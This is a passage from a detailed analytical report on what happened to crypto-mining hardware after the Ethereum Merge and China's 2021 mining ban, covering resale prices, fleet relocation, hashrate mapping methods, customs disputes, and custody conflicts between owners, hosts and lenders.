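Buyers learned very little about a used card's past. In *Graphics Card Prices Tank in China Weeks After Ethereum Merge* (Young, 2022), a Chinese merchant said of ex-mining cards, "I don't think any PC users will want them," and added that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a card has mined. Gamers worried that running near full capacity around the clock had worn out the components. Others argue that mining is gentler than gaming, because a mining card runs at a constant voltage with plenty of cooling, while a gaming card repeatedly heats up and cools down. Young reports both views but gives no test results for either.

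A card's model gives a rough limit on how long it could have mined. Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 in September 2020, so none had mined for more than two years by the Merge. That may be why Tom's Hardware thought a used card from the latest generation was "probably not that risky" but warned that older ones might have mined for most of four years. Used cards generally cost 10% to 15% less than new ones, whether or not they had mined. This small discount covered everything a buyer couldn't check, including the card's mining history.

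Prices give hints about which models miners were selling. The Radeon RX 5700 XT fell 21% in a month, to $218, and the RX 5700 fell 22%, while most cards lost less than 10%. The 5700 XT sold more units than any other card of its generation, and at $218 it cost less than the RTX 2060, even though it ran games at least 30% faster. Miners selling their cards could explain the sudden drop in early September, though the sales data don't identify the sellers. Tom's Hardware attributes the low price to Nvidia's marketing and a graphics feature the AMD card lacked, but both factors had existed for years, so they don't explain the timing.

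### China's price drop and Luxor's forecast

Shop prices in China fell sharply as the Merge approached. Peng's RTX 3080s went from about 8,000 yuan ($1,140) to 5,000 in three months. Another merchant in the same market said cheaper versions of the card had lost 1,000 to 2,000 yuan in two months, once talk of the Merge picked up. Peng partly blamed the pandemic, because hardly anyone was buying a new computer.

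In the days after the Merge, Harper forecast that card prices would fall a further 15% by the end of 2022 in the best case for sellers, 25% in the base case and 50% in the worst. He reasoned that Ethereum mining cards made up only about 30% of the graphics card market by value, and that many miners had already sold. Measured from August's eBay averages, the forecast implies the following prices.

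| Card | August 2022 | 1–14 September | Down 15% | Down 25% | Down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $463 | $430 | $394 | $347 | $232 |
| RTX 3080 | $665 | $609 | $565 | $499 | $333 |
| RTX 3090 | $957 | $897 | $813 | $718 | $479 |

Before miners' cards lost their Ethereum income, prices had already fallen about halfway to the level in the mildest of the three cases, and a further drop of 7% to 9% would have reached it. The September prices are too early to show which case came closest. Young reported in late September that supply chain problems were still keeping prices high in the West.

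Testing the forecast would require December average prices for the same models, and even those would not isolate the effect of the Merge, because Nvidia's RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October and new AMD and Intel cards were due soon after. Older cards lose value whenever a faster generation arrives, so prices could have fallen 25% even if no miners had sold their cards.

### Companies that kept their cards

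Large miners could also keep their cards and use them for other work. HIVE, a Canadian company, is the clearest case because it published the size of its fleet. It had roughly 38,000 Nvidia cards, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*, and together they supplied about 2.8 TH/s, or 0.3% of Ethereum's hashrate. The fleet included many cards not sold for gaming, such as the A4000, A5000 and A6000 for professional workstations and the A40 for data centres. Some of the A40s were already running cloud computing jobs in a pilot project before the Merge.

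Most of the cards first went on to mine another coin. Blockworks' *Ex-ETH Miner Hive Blockchain Eyes Buying Opportunities Post-Merge* reported that HIVE switched to Ethereum Classic straight after the Merge and expected a few weeks of "choppy waters". In 2023, the company was still converting its 38,000 cards into cloud infrastructure, according to HIVE Digital's *HIVE’s Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*. Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI* reported that HIVE kept some of them mining smaller coins.

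HIVE's cloud trial was bringing in just over $1 million a year when Blockworks' *Crypto miner Hive CEO anticipates $100M annual revenue from GPU computing* appeared in 2023. The chief executive hoped for $15 million that year and eventually $100 million, which would take about $2,600 a year from every card in the fleet. At the rates Ethereum miners earned in their last month, 2.8 TH/s of mining would have grossed about $24 million a year. The trial, which used only some of the cards, replaced about 4% of that lost revenue.

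Hut 8 had bought five Canadian data centres in early 2022, according to Blockworks' *New-look Hut 8 eyes AI-related opportunities after merger*, so it already had a computing business with paying customers. On an analyst call transcribed on Alpha Spread's *Hut 8 Corp* page, the company said it had moved 180 "GPU units" to its data centre in Kelowna, British Columbia, before the Merge and was moving the rest of its fleet. A unit could be a single card or a whole server, so the total could be 180 cards or, at four cards per server, 720.

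A year later, Hut 8's results showed little effect from the cards. Its computing business earned $4.5 million in the third quarter of 2023, up from $4.4 million a year earlier, according to Hut 8. The company did not launch a portal giving customers direct access to its GPUs until mid-November 2023, 14 months after the Merge, according to a later Hut 8 update.

Owners with only a few cards could do something similar through online marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where people rent out their computers to strangers by the hour. The card's owner and location stay the same when its users change, so a custody record would not change either.

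### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-known company to come out of Ethereum mining. Its founders ran a hedge fund and bought their first graphics card in 2016 to experiment with mining, according to Contrary Research. When the fund closed, they set up a mining business in a New Jersey garage. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 share sale states that the company was formed in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation and renamed CoreWeave in December 2019. By then it had started renting out its chips for work other than mining.

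According to its prospectus, CoreWeave stopped mining on 30 September 2022, two weeks after the Merge. The company was already in the AI business, but mining and related services still brought in $9.7 million of its $25.5 million revenue that year, or 38%. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) wrongly gives 61%, because it divides the $9.7 million by $15.8 million. The $15.8 million covers only the businesses that CoreWeave kept, and its accounts list the mining revenue separately.

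CoreWeave's revenue then grew from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024, and by the end of 2024 the company ran more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres.

CoreWeave's accounts suggest that it built its AI business on new hardware rather than reused mining cards. It spent $72 million on property and equipment in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024. It mostly carried over experience in buying and running graphics chips from its mining business, along with its early cloud customers.

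The old cards are harder to trace. When CoreWeave closed its mining business, it wrote down assets by $4.5 million and sold equipment for $207,000, about the price of 480 used RTX 3070s at the time, so it sold very little. Some of the cards probably moved to cloud work, since the prospectus describes mining as one use of the company's general computing capacity. But the note on the closure lists only dollar amounts, not the number of cards.

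CoreWeave had also hosted and managed customers' mining machines for a share of the revenue. Because the customers owned these machines, any later sale or reuse would not appear in CoreWeave's accounts.

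## How bitcoin machines left China in 2021, and how their location was inferred

When Chinese officials turned against mining in May 2021, owners of bitcoin ASICs shipped the machines abroad, sold them to other miners or went on mining in secret. They could not turn to gamers or cloud customers, as some owners of graphics cards did a year later. It is still hard to say how common each choice was, because the main evidence of where bitcoin machines run comes from internet addresses, which miners can disguise.

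### How much hardware was in China

China's share of bitcoin mining was shrinking well before the crackdown. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, put it at 75.5% in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021.

Chinese miners were also used to moving. In the rainy season of 2020, Sichuan's share of the country's hashrate rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Miners were following cheap hydropower south and would return to Xinjiang's coal power when the rain stopped. These percentages don't prove that any particular machine moved, since one farm could have switched off as another switched on. But an owner would lose a lot of money by leaving a machine idle for half the year, so most of the shift probably came from miners moving their machines.

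Nobody counted the bitcoin machines in China in spring 2021, but a rough estimate is 1.2 million. The network ran at about 149 EH/s in January, based on the American share and hashrate that Cambridge University published for that month, and China's 46% share was about 69 EH/s. Bit Digital, a New York mining company that kept most of its hardware in China, owned machines that averaged 56 TH/s in April. The estimate assumes that its fleet was typical, and a newer or older mix would change it by hundreds of thousands.

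### The fall and the recovery

Bitcoin's hashrate fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, five weeks after the State Council committee's statement, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the crackdown, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s.

Daily hashrate estimates are noisy because miners find only about 144 blocks on a normal day, and luck alone moves that number by around 8%, or more when few machines are running. Monthly averages are steadier. The Cambridge figures imply averages of about 120 EH/s in June, 121 in August, 137 in September and 188 in January.

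Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported that the United States had 35.4% of the world's hashrate at the end of August, more than double its April share. Much of that increase came from the fall in the world total. If all Chinese machines had shut down and nothing else had changed, the total would have shrunk to 54% of its former size, and every other country's share would have grown by a factor of 1.85. The third column below applies that factor to the April shares.

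| Country | April 2021 | If China had simply switched off | August 2021, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 8.5% | 3.1% |

The United States and Kazakhstan gained more share than they would have automatically as China's share fell, and Russia and Iran gained less. Hashrate is a better guide here than share. US hashrate rose from 26.18 EH/s in June 2021 to 42.74 in August and 70.97 in January 2022.

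Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners to stop, and the government raised their taxes and cracked down on unregistered miners. By January 2022, the hashrate had fallen to 24.79 EH/s.

### One company's machines

Bit Digital published how many machines it had in each country, so its reports, unlike network totals, can show how long it takes to move a machine. The company began moving its fleet to North America in October 2020, seven months before the crackdown, and suspended its remaining Chinese operations on 21 June 2021.

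| Date | Machines owned | In China | In transit or awaiting installation | Installed in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2021 | 43,606 | 35,090 | 2,130 | 8,516 |
| 30 June 2021 | 32,500 | 9,484 | 14,500 | 8,516 |
| 31 December 2021 | 27,744 | 0 | – | – |
| 15 March 2022 | – | 0 | – | about 39% of the fleet |

The April figures come from The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US*, which also lists the Chinese machines by province, with 19,060 in Sichuan, 12,830 in Xinjiang and 3,200 in Yunnan. The April row adds up to 2,130 more machines than the company owned. That is also the number in transit, so those machines seem to have been counted twice, once in transit and once in a country. A custody record that lists places but has no entry for shipments could lead to the same mistake.

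Bit Digital's machine counts for the second quarter do add up. The company started the quarter with 40,965 machines, bought 3,515 on the Chinese spot market, sold 11,608 and abandoned 372, which leaves 32,500 (Bit Digital, 2021). It also listed the models in each group. The abandoned machines were broken or worn out, and the company left them in mainland China.

The sold machines, a third of those Bit Digital had in China, leave the larger gap in its record because it didn't name the buyers. It sold them because it expected better returns from newer models or because it thought they would not suit a long journey, and it received $5.4 million, or about $465 each. Nearly three quarters were Bitmain Antminer T17s. They were presumably sold inside China, and the new owners could have sent them to Kazakhstan or kept mining quietly in China.

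Bit Digital was also a buyer. Blockworks' *Bit Digital Cashes in on Chinese Mining Exodus* quotes Bit Digital's chief executive, Bryan Bullett, describing an "historic disruption" in prices as Chinese operators offered machines on the spot market in what he believed were extraordinary volumes. He had an interest in saying so because he was telling investors that the company might make large purchases. In the quarter of the ban, Bit Digital bought fewer than a third as many machines as it sold.

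### Waiting for a place to plug in

In July 2021 Bit Digital expected to finish the move early in the third quarter. It later warned that the last shipments might arrive early in the fourth, according to Forkast. The last machines left China by 30 September, 101 days after the shutdown, and all had reached North America by 17 November, according to the company's annual results (Bit Digital, 2022). Shipping finished three to four months later than first expected.

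Installation was delayed much longer. Four months after the last machine arrived, Bit Digital had deployed about 39% of its fleet. If that percentage refers to machines, the company had deployed roughly 10,800, only 2,300 more than it had running in North America on June 30. It aimed to plug in the rest in the second half of 2022, more than a year after the shutdown in China.

Before the crackdown, Bit Digital installed 2,920 machines in North America in the first quarter of 2021 and another 3,496 in April, according to its first-quarter update. The installed total then did not change for two months, while the number of machines in transit or awaiting installation grew by more than 12,000.

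Bit Digital's American machines ran in buildings owned by Compute North, a hosting company. In The Block's *Atlas Mining is migrating a large supply of Bitcoin miners* (2021), Compute North's chief executive, Dave Perrill, said the company had sold all its space for the third and fourth quarters, so its Chinese customers would have to wait until the following year. Each customer wanted between 30 and 150 megawatts.

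Even after a miner signed a hosting contract, the host often still had to build the site. Bit Digital signed for 60 megawatts of hosting in the second quarter and another 135 in the third. It said it had contracted enough power for a fleet about twice the size of its own, yet most of its machines were idle.

The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* cites an estimate that each idle machine lost its owner 170 yuan ($26.70) in profit a day. That estimate must refer to newer models than most of Bit Digital's, which each brought in around $10 a day before costs at the coin price of late June. Even at $10 a day each, an owner with 14,500 machines in crates would lose $145,000 in revenue a day.

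The shortage of rack space also determined which machines were worth moving. Hosts sell power, so owners want as much hashrate as possible from each megawatt. Atlas Mining, a Singapore company that had mined in China, signed up for just over 100 megawatts at Compute North and expected 3.7 EH/s from it. That works out at about 27 joules per terahash, slightly better than the best machines of 2020. Bit Digital's fleet, at around 60 joules per terahash, would produce less than half as much hashrate from the same power.

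Atlas must have planned to fill most of those racks with new machines, and it said it had bought more than 200,000 units of the latest generation. Much of what The Block called a migration consisted of orders for new machines. A Chinese company could move its mining business to the United States while its old machines went to someone else.

Some companies built their own space instead. BIT Mining, a different company from Bit Digital, put another $11 million into a site in Ohio to add 65 megawatts, for a planned total of 150. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists available hosting, cheap power and friendly laws among the likely reasons miners had gathered in a few American states. By its figures, Georgia, Texas and Kentucky had more than half of the country's hashrate at the end of 2021.

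### How Cambridge mapped the machines

All the country shares for 2021 come from the mining map of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The centre's *Methodology* describes how its researchers built the map.

1. A mining machine connects to its pool over the internet, and the pool's server logs the IP address, the number that identifies the connection. Software can match most IP addresses to a country.
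2. The pool adds up the hashrate behind the addresses in each country, and sometimes in each province, and averages it over a day, a month or something in between.
3. The pool sends those totals to Cambridge under a pseudonym. Cambridge never receives the addresses.
4. The researchers check the totals against public hashrate data and merge the pools' figures by hand, so that nobody can work out any one pool's business from the result.
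5. They scale the merged sample up to the whole network.

The sample came from three or four pools (BTC.com, Poolin, ViaBTC and Foundry) and covered 32% to 38% of bitcoin's hashrate. The map's accuracy depends on the assumptions that IP addresses show where the machines are, that the pools' customers resemble miners in general, and that, where a pool supplies figures for provinces or states, its customers there resemble other miners in the same country.

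The second assumption is doubtful for 2021. Most of the pools in the sample had been based in China, which probably exaggerated China's share in the early years. Foundry, an American pool, joined the sample in February 2021, and the American share rose from 10.55% in January to 21.81% in June. Some of that growth may simply be Foundry's customers entering the sample. ViaBTC's data end in November 2021, so the map for January 2022 uses a different set of pools from the map for August 2021.

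The researchers had considered listing mines one by one, which would have been closer to a register. They decided against it because such a list needs constant updating, relies on sources that are hard to verify and could expose individual operators. A government register would face the same problems, except that a government can require owners to report.

### How the map went wrong

China's hashrate on the map fell to zero in July and August 2021. In September it rose to 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the world total, second only to the United States.

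Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, because it would have meant finding sites, power and connections for about 550,000 machines at 56 TH/s each. The Cambridge researchers think it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped. During the summer, miners probably hid behind foreign proxy servers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay traffic so that the pool records the relay's address instead of the miner's. As the ban settled in, they grew more confident and switched to relays inside China, so their hashrate reappeared there.

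The map's other numbers support this reading. Between August and September the network grew by about 16 EH/s, while China's reported hashrate rose by 30 EH/s. Reported hashrate everywhere else must therefore have fallen by roughly 14 EH/s, in a month when miners were rushing to install machines abroad. The American share fell to 27.7%, according to the South China Morning Post, which means American hashrate fell by nearly 5 EH/s. The simplest explanation is that part of the hashrate credited to the United States and other countries in August had been in China all along. If so, some of the apparent American gain that summer came from machines that were still in China.

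Mathis wrote in October 2021 that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in China, and the newest data at the time showed no miners there. Cambridge published the September figures in May 2022. For those seven months, anyone who relied on the map had no reason to think otherwise, although people in the industry had long suspected that covert mining went on.

Miners who use a proxy normally prefer a nearby one, because a machine that connects through a distant server receives new blocks late and wastes work on puzzles that others have already solved. Cambridge's researchers therefore think hidden locations distort the map only moderately, except after a sudden shock such as a ban, when avoiding detection is worth more to miners than the lost revenue. A ban is also when governments and researchers most want to know where the machines are.

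Before the ban, one pool's data showed an implausible amount of mining in Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast. The researchers were confident the machines were somewhere in China, so they spread that hashrate across the other provinces in proportion to each one's share. By contrast, a relay in Frankfurt doesn't show which country the machines are in. After the ban, in January 2022, the map showed Germany and Ireland with a combined 5% of the world's hashrate, more than Russia, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either Germany or Ireland.

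Miners who stayed also tried to hide from their power companies by not drawing too much power from any one spot, according to an industry insider whom the South China Morning Post calls Bob. The Cambridge team also mentions off-grid power and small, scattered sites. A large farm that splits into dozens of small ones leaves fewer traces of every kind, and a single holder may no longer have custody of all its machines.

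Taken at face value, the map gives a surprising account of the recovery after August.

| Country | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 39.6 | +39.6 |
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | +2.9 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | +0.6 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Iran | 3.8 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| Whole network | 120.7 | 187.6 | +66.8 |

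China contributed more to the rebound than the United States did. If China really had 69 EH/s before the ban, it had regained more than half of that seven months after the ban, though some of it would have come from new machines. The researchers attribute Russia's decline to political risk, but the same pattern would appear if Chinese miners had stopped using Russian relays.

### China's share since then

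The Cambridge map's pool data end in January 2022. The main running estimate now comes from Hashrate Index, the research site of the mining company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world in the last quarter of 2025, with 14.1% of the hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) described this as slightly up from the previous quarter and also reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang.

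*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the newest and lowest figure for China, 12.2% of the network in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. Philpot attributes part of the fall to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. Low returns from mining were shrinking the whole network, but China's hashrate fell by about a fifth from the end of 2025 while the network's fell by about a tenth, so low returns probably don't explain all of China's decline. Kazakhstan, which took in machines from China in 2021, had dropped out of the top ten.

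Luxor's estimates use a different method from the Cambridge series. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (Hashrate Index, 2026) explains that Luxor combines pool data with records of machine sales and data on the spread of firmware, the software that controls a machine. Luxor sells pool services, firmware and machines itself, so it has information that Cambridge lacked, but its data is biased towards the markets where it does business. Covert miners in Xinjiang can hide from Luxor much as they hid from the pools Cambridge used. The drop from 21% on the Cambridge map to 12% on Luxor's may therefore reflect the change of method as much as any change in China.

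According to both sources, mining in China continued on a large scale after the ban. At 100 TH/s per machine, 115 EH/s would take more than a million machines, about as many as China may have had in the spring of 2021. At the speed of an Antminer S21 Pro, it would take about 490,000. Either way, miners must have started running many new machines in China after mining became illegal there.

### Recognising machines by the numbers they find

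Bitcoin's blocks contain a clue to the model of the machine that found them. Each block includes the nonce, an arbitrary number that a miner changes on every attempt. A plot of winning nonces over the years shows horizontal streaks where they are rare. If machines searched the possible nonces evenly, the winning ones would be spread evenly too.

Helmy (2020), in *Coin Metrics' State of the Network*, traced the streaks to two families of Bitmain machines, the Antminer S7 and S9, whose chips seem to skip certain ranges of nonces. Skipping does the owner little harm because every nonce has the same chance of winning. The evidence is mostly timing. The streaks became clear in late 2015, just after the first S7s reached customers, narrowed in late 2016 as the S9 took over, and faded around the time the S17 replaced the S9.

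BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had suggested instead that the streaks came from a hidden version of AsicBoost, a shortcut in the mining calculation. But the streaks are plainly visible between August 2017, when a change to Bitcoin's software made that version practically unusable, and October 2018, when firmware for the open version first appeared.

Helmy also sorted the blocks by mining pool, using the name that most pools write into the blocks they find. The streaks were sharper in blocks from Antpool and BTC.com, which Bitmain owned, and ViaBTC, in which it had invested. This would be expected if those pools' customers used more Bitmain machines. Pools add their names voluntarily and could fake them, though Helmy saw no sign of large-scale faking.

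Coin Metrics' *The Signal & The Nonce* later extended the idea to every major machine, using nonce patterns from real hardware. The logic can be written as one equation for each range of nonces:

share of winning nonces in a range = sum over all models of (model's share of hashrate × fraction of its nonces that fall in that range)

Suppose S9s never tried a range containing 10% of all nonces, and every other machine searched evenly. If S9s had half of the network's hashrate, about 5% of winning nonces would fall in that range. Researchers who observe 5% can therefore work backwards to the S9s' share. With many ranges and a known pattern for each model, they can estimate the shares of many models at once.

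The results match what is known about the machines. According to No BS Bitcoin's *Tracing ASIC Fingerprints to Reshape Our Understanding of Bitcoin Mining*, which quotes the paper, S9s from 2016 kept running for years and only recently became too rare to detect. The S17 disappeared quickly because many units had a faulty control board. Buyers of second-hand machines need this kind of information to tell which old models are still worth running.

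Coin Metrics acknowledges that the method is unreliable for rare models. Miners find 2,016 blocks in two weeks, so a model with 1% of the hashrate accounts for only about 20 of them, and chance could easily make that 15 or 25. The method could not detect a single company's fleet.

The estimates are also less reliable when machines are being moved. To calculate electronic waste, Coin Metrics assumes that once a model's hashrate has peaked, every later drop comes from machines that have gone offline for good. In the summer of 2021, that assumption would have counted machines in transit as scrap. Blocks show that a model is running somewhere, but not who owns the machines or which country they are in, because neither affects the nonce.

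Pool operators could learn more than Coin Metrics could. Miners constantly send their pool near-misses, results that don't win a block but prove they are working, and each one includes a nonce. A pool could in principle use the nonces to identify the machine model behind each connection and match it to an IP address. It would then have a model, an approximate location and a date for every machine whose operator isn't hiding its location but, as with Ethereum's pools, no serial number or owner.

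### Trouble at the American border

Customs officers are among the few outsiders who handle mining machines one shipment at a time, with an importer's name and an invoice for each. From 2024, American customs paid much closer attention to the machines, for two reasons.

In the autumn of 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection began holding Bitmain's newest models, the Antminer S21 and T21. By late November, hundreds of machines had been waiting for more than a month, according to ForkLog's *US Customs Detain Antminer Shipments at Ports* (2024). Bitcoin News wrote that seven mining companies had reported disruption and that holding fees had passed $200,000 in some cases.

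Customs officers later seized some machines. Blockspace, a trade publication, saw a customs letter stating that officers had seized an Antminer S21 Pro at San Francisco's airport on 10 January 2025, and a source told it that officers had taken $5 million worth of equipment from one owner. The action had also spread to machines from MicroBT and Canaan, Bitmain's main competitors.

The reason for the seizures is uncertain. Blockspace thought the first detentions probably happened because the machines contained chips from Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip company that later faced American trade restrictions. But the letter cites rules on unapproved communications equipment and radio interference, and Blockspace reports that customs acted at the request of the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces those rules. Neither agency had commented when the article appeared.

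The second dispute is about where the machines were made. The United States charges an extra 25% duty on most mining machines of Chinese origin, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Bitmain moved its manufacturing out of China after the first round of these tariffs in 2018, so its American customers imported the machines as non-Chinese.

US customs told IREN, a bitcoin mining company, that machines imported between April 2024 and February 2025 came from China and that the company owed about $100 million in tariffs, according to TheEnergyMag's *IREN Challenges $100M US Tariff Reassessment Over Bitcoin Miner Imports* (2025). At a 25% duty, that corresponds to around $400 million of hardware. IREN planned to contest the claim, as its supplier had provided certificates of origin, invoices and shipping documents listing a different origin.

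CleanSpark, another American miner, disclosed a similar claim in its accounts for the year to September 2025. Its liability could reach about $185 million plus interest if customs applied the duty to everything it had imported since April 2024. The company considered the claim baseless and had set no money aside.

These machines were new and came with full paperwork from the seller, yet customs and the buyers disagreed about where they were made. A machine's origin is open to argument when its chips come from one country and it is assembled in another, and whoever makes the first entry in a custody record may have a financial stake in the answer. CleanSpark received its first invoices in late May 2025, about a year after the machines they covered had entered the country.

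## When the owner, the host and the lender of a mining machine are different parties

Many owners of mining machines have never seen them. A customer in one country buys a machine through a broker, who places it with a host in another country that powers and repairs it. If the buyer borrowed the money, the lender also has a claim on the machine and can take it if the loan goes unpaid. Each party's records typically cover only part of the machine's history.

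| Party | Usual paperwork | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Invoice, service contract | Model, price, number of machines | The rack, and any later move |
| Broker | Customer accounts, contract with the host | Which customer paid for which machines | What happens inside the host's building |
| Host | Rack list, power readings | Where the machine is and whether it runs | The customers behind the broker |
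| Lender | Loan agreement, schedule of machines | The borrower, the machines pledged, sometimes an agreed location | Whether the machines are still there |
| Mining pool | Account, payout address | Who collects the income | The owner |

Anyone who held all five sets of papers could put together a decent custody record. But each party can do its own job without the others' papers, so usually no one asks how they fit together until the parties are in a dispute.

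### Two thousand owners with machines in Siberia

Compass Mining, of Austin, Texas, was a broker of this kind. It had 11,000 customers in April 2022, most of them with one to five machines, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Crypto-Mining Company Sells Gear Stuck in Russia to Avoid Sanction* (2022). About 2,000 of them owned machines in Siberia, in buildings run by BitRiver, which the U.S. Treasury sanctioned on 20 April. BitRiver hosted machines but did not mine for itself, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Sanctions target Russian cryptocurrency mining* (2022). Bloomberg's article called BitRiver a rival of Compass and did not mention that the company was holding the machines.

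The Siberian machines drew 12 megawatts and were worth about $30 million. At around 3 kilowatts each, that is roughly 4,000 machines, or two per customer, with each pair worth about $15,000. Two days after the sanctions, Compass's chief executive, Whit Gibbs, told Bloomberg that the machines couldn't leave Russia and that he was looking for buyers there. He expected to recover most of their value and pass it on to the owners. Compass had planned to send another 10 megawatts of machines to Russia that year, but redirected them to sites in North America.

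Gibbs did not explain why the machines were stuck, but BitRiver's staff would have had to unplug and pack them, and Compass needed a licence under the sanctions to arrange that. Selling the machines inside Russia would have avoided shipping them. If the sale had gone through, a company that didn't own the machines would have sold them, perhaps without their leaving the racks.

It did not work for at least some customers, a group of whom sued Compass nine months later over machines that BitRiver still held. CriptoNoticias counted more than 20 plaintiffs and put the claim at over $2 million. ForkLog's *Compass Mining asked to return $1.75 million for equipment located in Russia* dated the filing to 17 January 2023. Even $1.75 million split among 20 plaintiffs would be nearly $90,000 each, about six times what the average customer had in Siberia. The plaintiffs were either unusually large customers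 or were claiming for more than the hardware, such as lost income.

The plaintiffs alleged fraud, breach of contract and negligence. They said Compass had made no attempt to get the machines back after it stopped working with BitRiver, and should have told BitRiver that it was only an intermediary and that its customers owned the machines. They also complained that the machines ran at most 50% to 60% of the time, although Compass had advertised 95%. According to the complaint, BitRiver had ignored the plaintiffs' own requests. ForkLog's English wording of the reason is unclear, but it most likely means that BitRiver did not recognise them as the owners. That would be unsurprising if BitRiver's contract was with Compass and its records listed the machines as Compass's.

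Compass called the claims false and said it could not "conduct or even facilitate any business relationship" with BitRiver, the Russian host. The plaintiffs replied that the sanctions let Americans wind down or withdraw from existing investments in Russia. That permission may not extend to dealing with a particular company on the sanctions list, however, and BitRiver, which had the machines, was on it. Compass's terms of service also helped its case. They required customers to arrange and pay for the return of their equipment once the agreement ended and they had paid what they owed. To do that, a customer had to ask BitRiver, which was not a party to the agreement.

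On 18 January, a district judge dismissed the complaint because of several deficiencies, gave the plaintiffs until 3 February to file a second amended version, and warned that missing the deadline would end the case. The phrase "second amended" suggests that the 17 January filing was already a revision, which may explain the two different sums. The dismissal did not settle whether Compass should have recovered the machines, or who was entitled to them.

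In April 2022, Compass had a record of who owned each machine and which host held it. But once Compass broke with BitRiver, only BitRiver could say whether a given machine was running and who was collecting the bitcoin. The ownership record had also become useless, because BitRiver could act on it but didn't accept it.

Hosts have shut owners out in the United States too, but there the owners could go to a court with power over the host. Law360's *Host Co. Can’t Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025) reported that in March 2025 a Delaware judge temporarily barred Mawson Hosting from using, or blocking access to, more than 20,000 machines in a converted steel mill in Pennsylvania. The companies behind the machines said Mawson had locked them out, supposedly over a $17,000 interest charge and their plans to move elsewhere. The parties knew where the machines were and who claimed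 them, so the order only had to deal with who could use them.

### How lenders took back mining fleets

Lenders financed many of the machines that miners bought during the 2021 boom. New York Digital Investment Group (NYDIG), one of the largest, lent about $378 million against mining machines between October 2020 and May 2022, according to TheMinerMag data cited by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Bitcoin fell from about $45,000 in March 2022 to around $20,000 in October, which reduced the value of the collateral and left borrowers short of income to repay. NYDIG took over or forced the sale of tens of thousands of machines.

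| Borrower | Machines | Debt | Debt per machine | Value of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronghold | about 26,200 | $67.4 million | $2,570 | under $50 million, August 2022 |
| Core Scientific | 27,403 | $38.6 million | $1,410 | about $25 million, February 2023 |
| Iris Energy's subsidiaries | about 37,800 | over $113 million | $2,990 | well below the debt, August 2023 |

Stronghold Digital Mining, a Pennsylvania company, returned its financed machines to its lenders by agreement, which cleared a debt larger than the machines were worth. It had not guaranteed the loans, so the lenders could claim only the equipment, and by June 2022 it was running about a third of its machines, according to Fortune (2022).

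Stronghold Digital Mining's *Form 8-K* (2023), a report to American regulators, sets out how the handover worked.

1. Stronghold cleaned, packed and shipped the machines at its own expense.
2. The lender had 14 days to inspect them, with a possible extension of seven.
3. If machines failed the inspection, Stronghold had to replace them once their value passed a set threshold.
4. When the lender accepted a batch, a bill of sale transferred ownership and cancelled the matching part of the debt.

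The parties signed the deal on 16 August 2022 and completed it on 26 October. The filing is close to a proper custody entry because it gives the previous holder, the two sites the machines left (the Panther Creek and Scrubgrass power plants) and a date for each batch. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Stronghold would return all the machines to NYDIG, but the filing shows that machines accounting for $27.4 million of the debt, about 41%, went to BankProv, a Massachusetts savings bank that was also a party to the deal.

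Ownership could pass to the lenders "or their designees", but the filing does not name the designees or give a destination for the machines. It also describes the transfer of six batches and calls the last one the seventh, although the amounts add up to the full $67.4 million.

Core Scientific was already bankrupt when it gave up its machines, so it needed a court's permission. The court allowed it to ship the 27,403 machines to NYDIG over several months in exchange for cancellation of the loan. The exact count and the $25 million valuation are on record because of the bankruptcy.

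In January 2023 Greenidge, another American miner, transferred 2.8 EH/s of machines to its lender, NYDIG, and began hosting machines for it. The transfer reduced Greenidge's debt to $21 million. TheEnergyMag's *Greenidge Sells 44MW Bitcoin Mining Site to NYDIG, Settles $21M Debt* (2023) estimated that NYDIG had received at least another 9 EH/s from Core Scientific, Stronghold and Iris Energy, not counting undisclosed private deals. At Greenidge, the machines' owner changed but their holder, location and probably their mining software did not, so a custody record that tracks only holders would have no new entry.

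### Iris Energy and its subsidiaries

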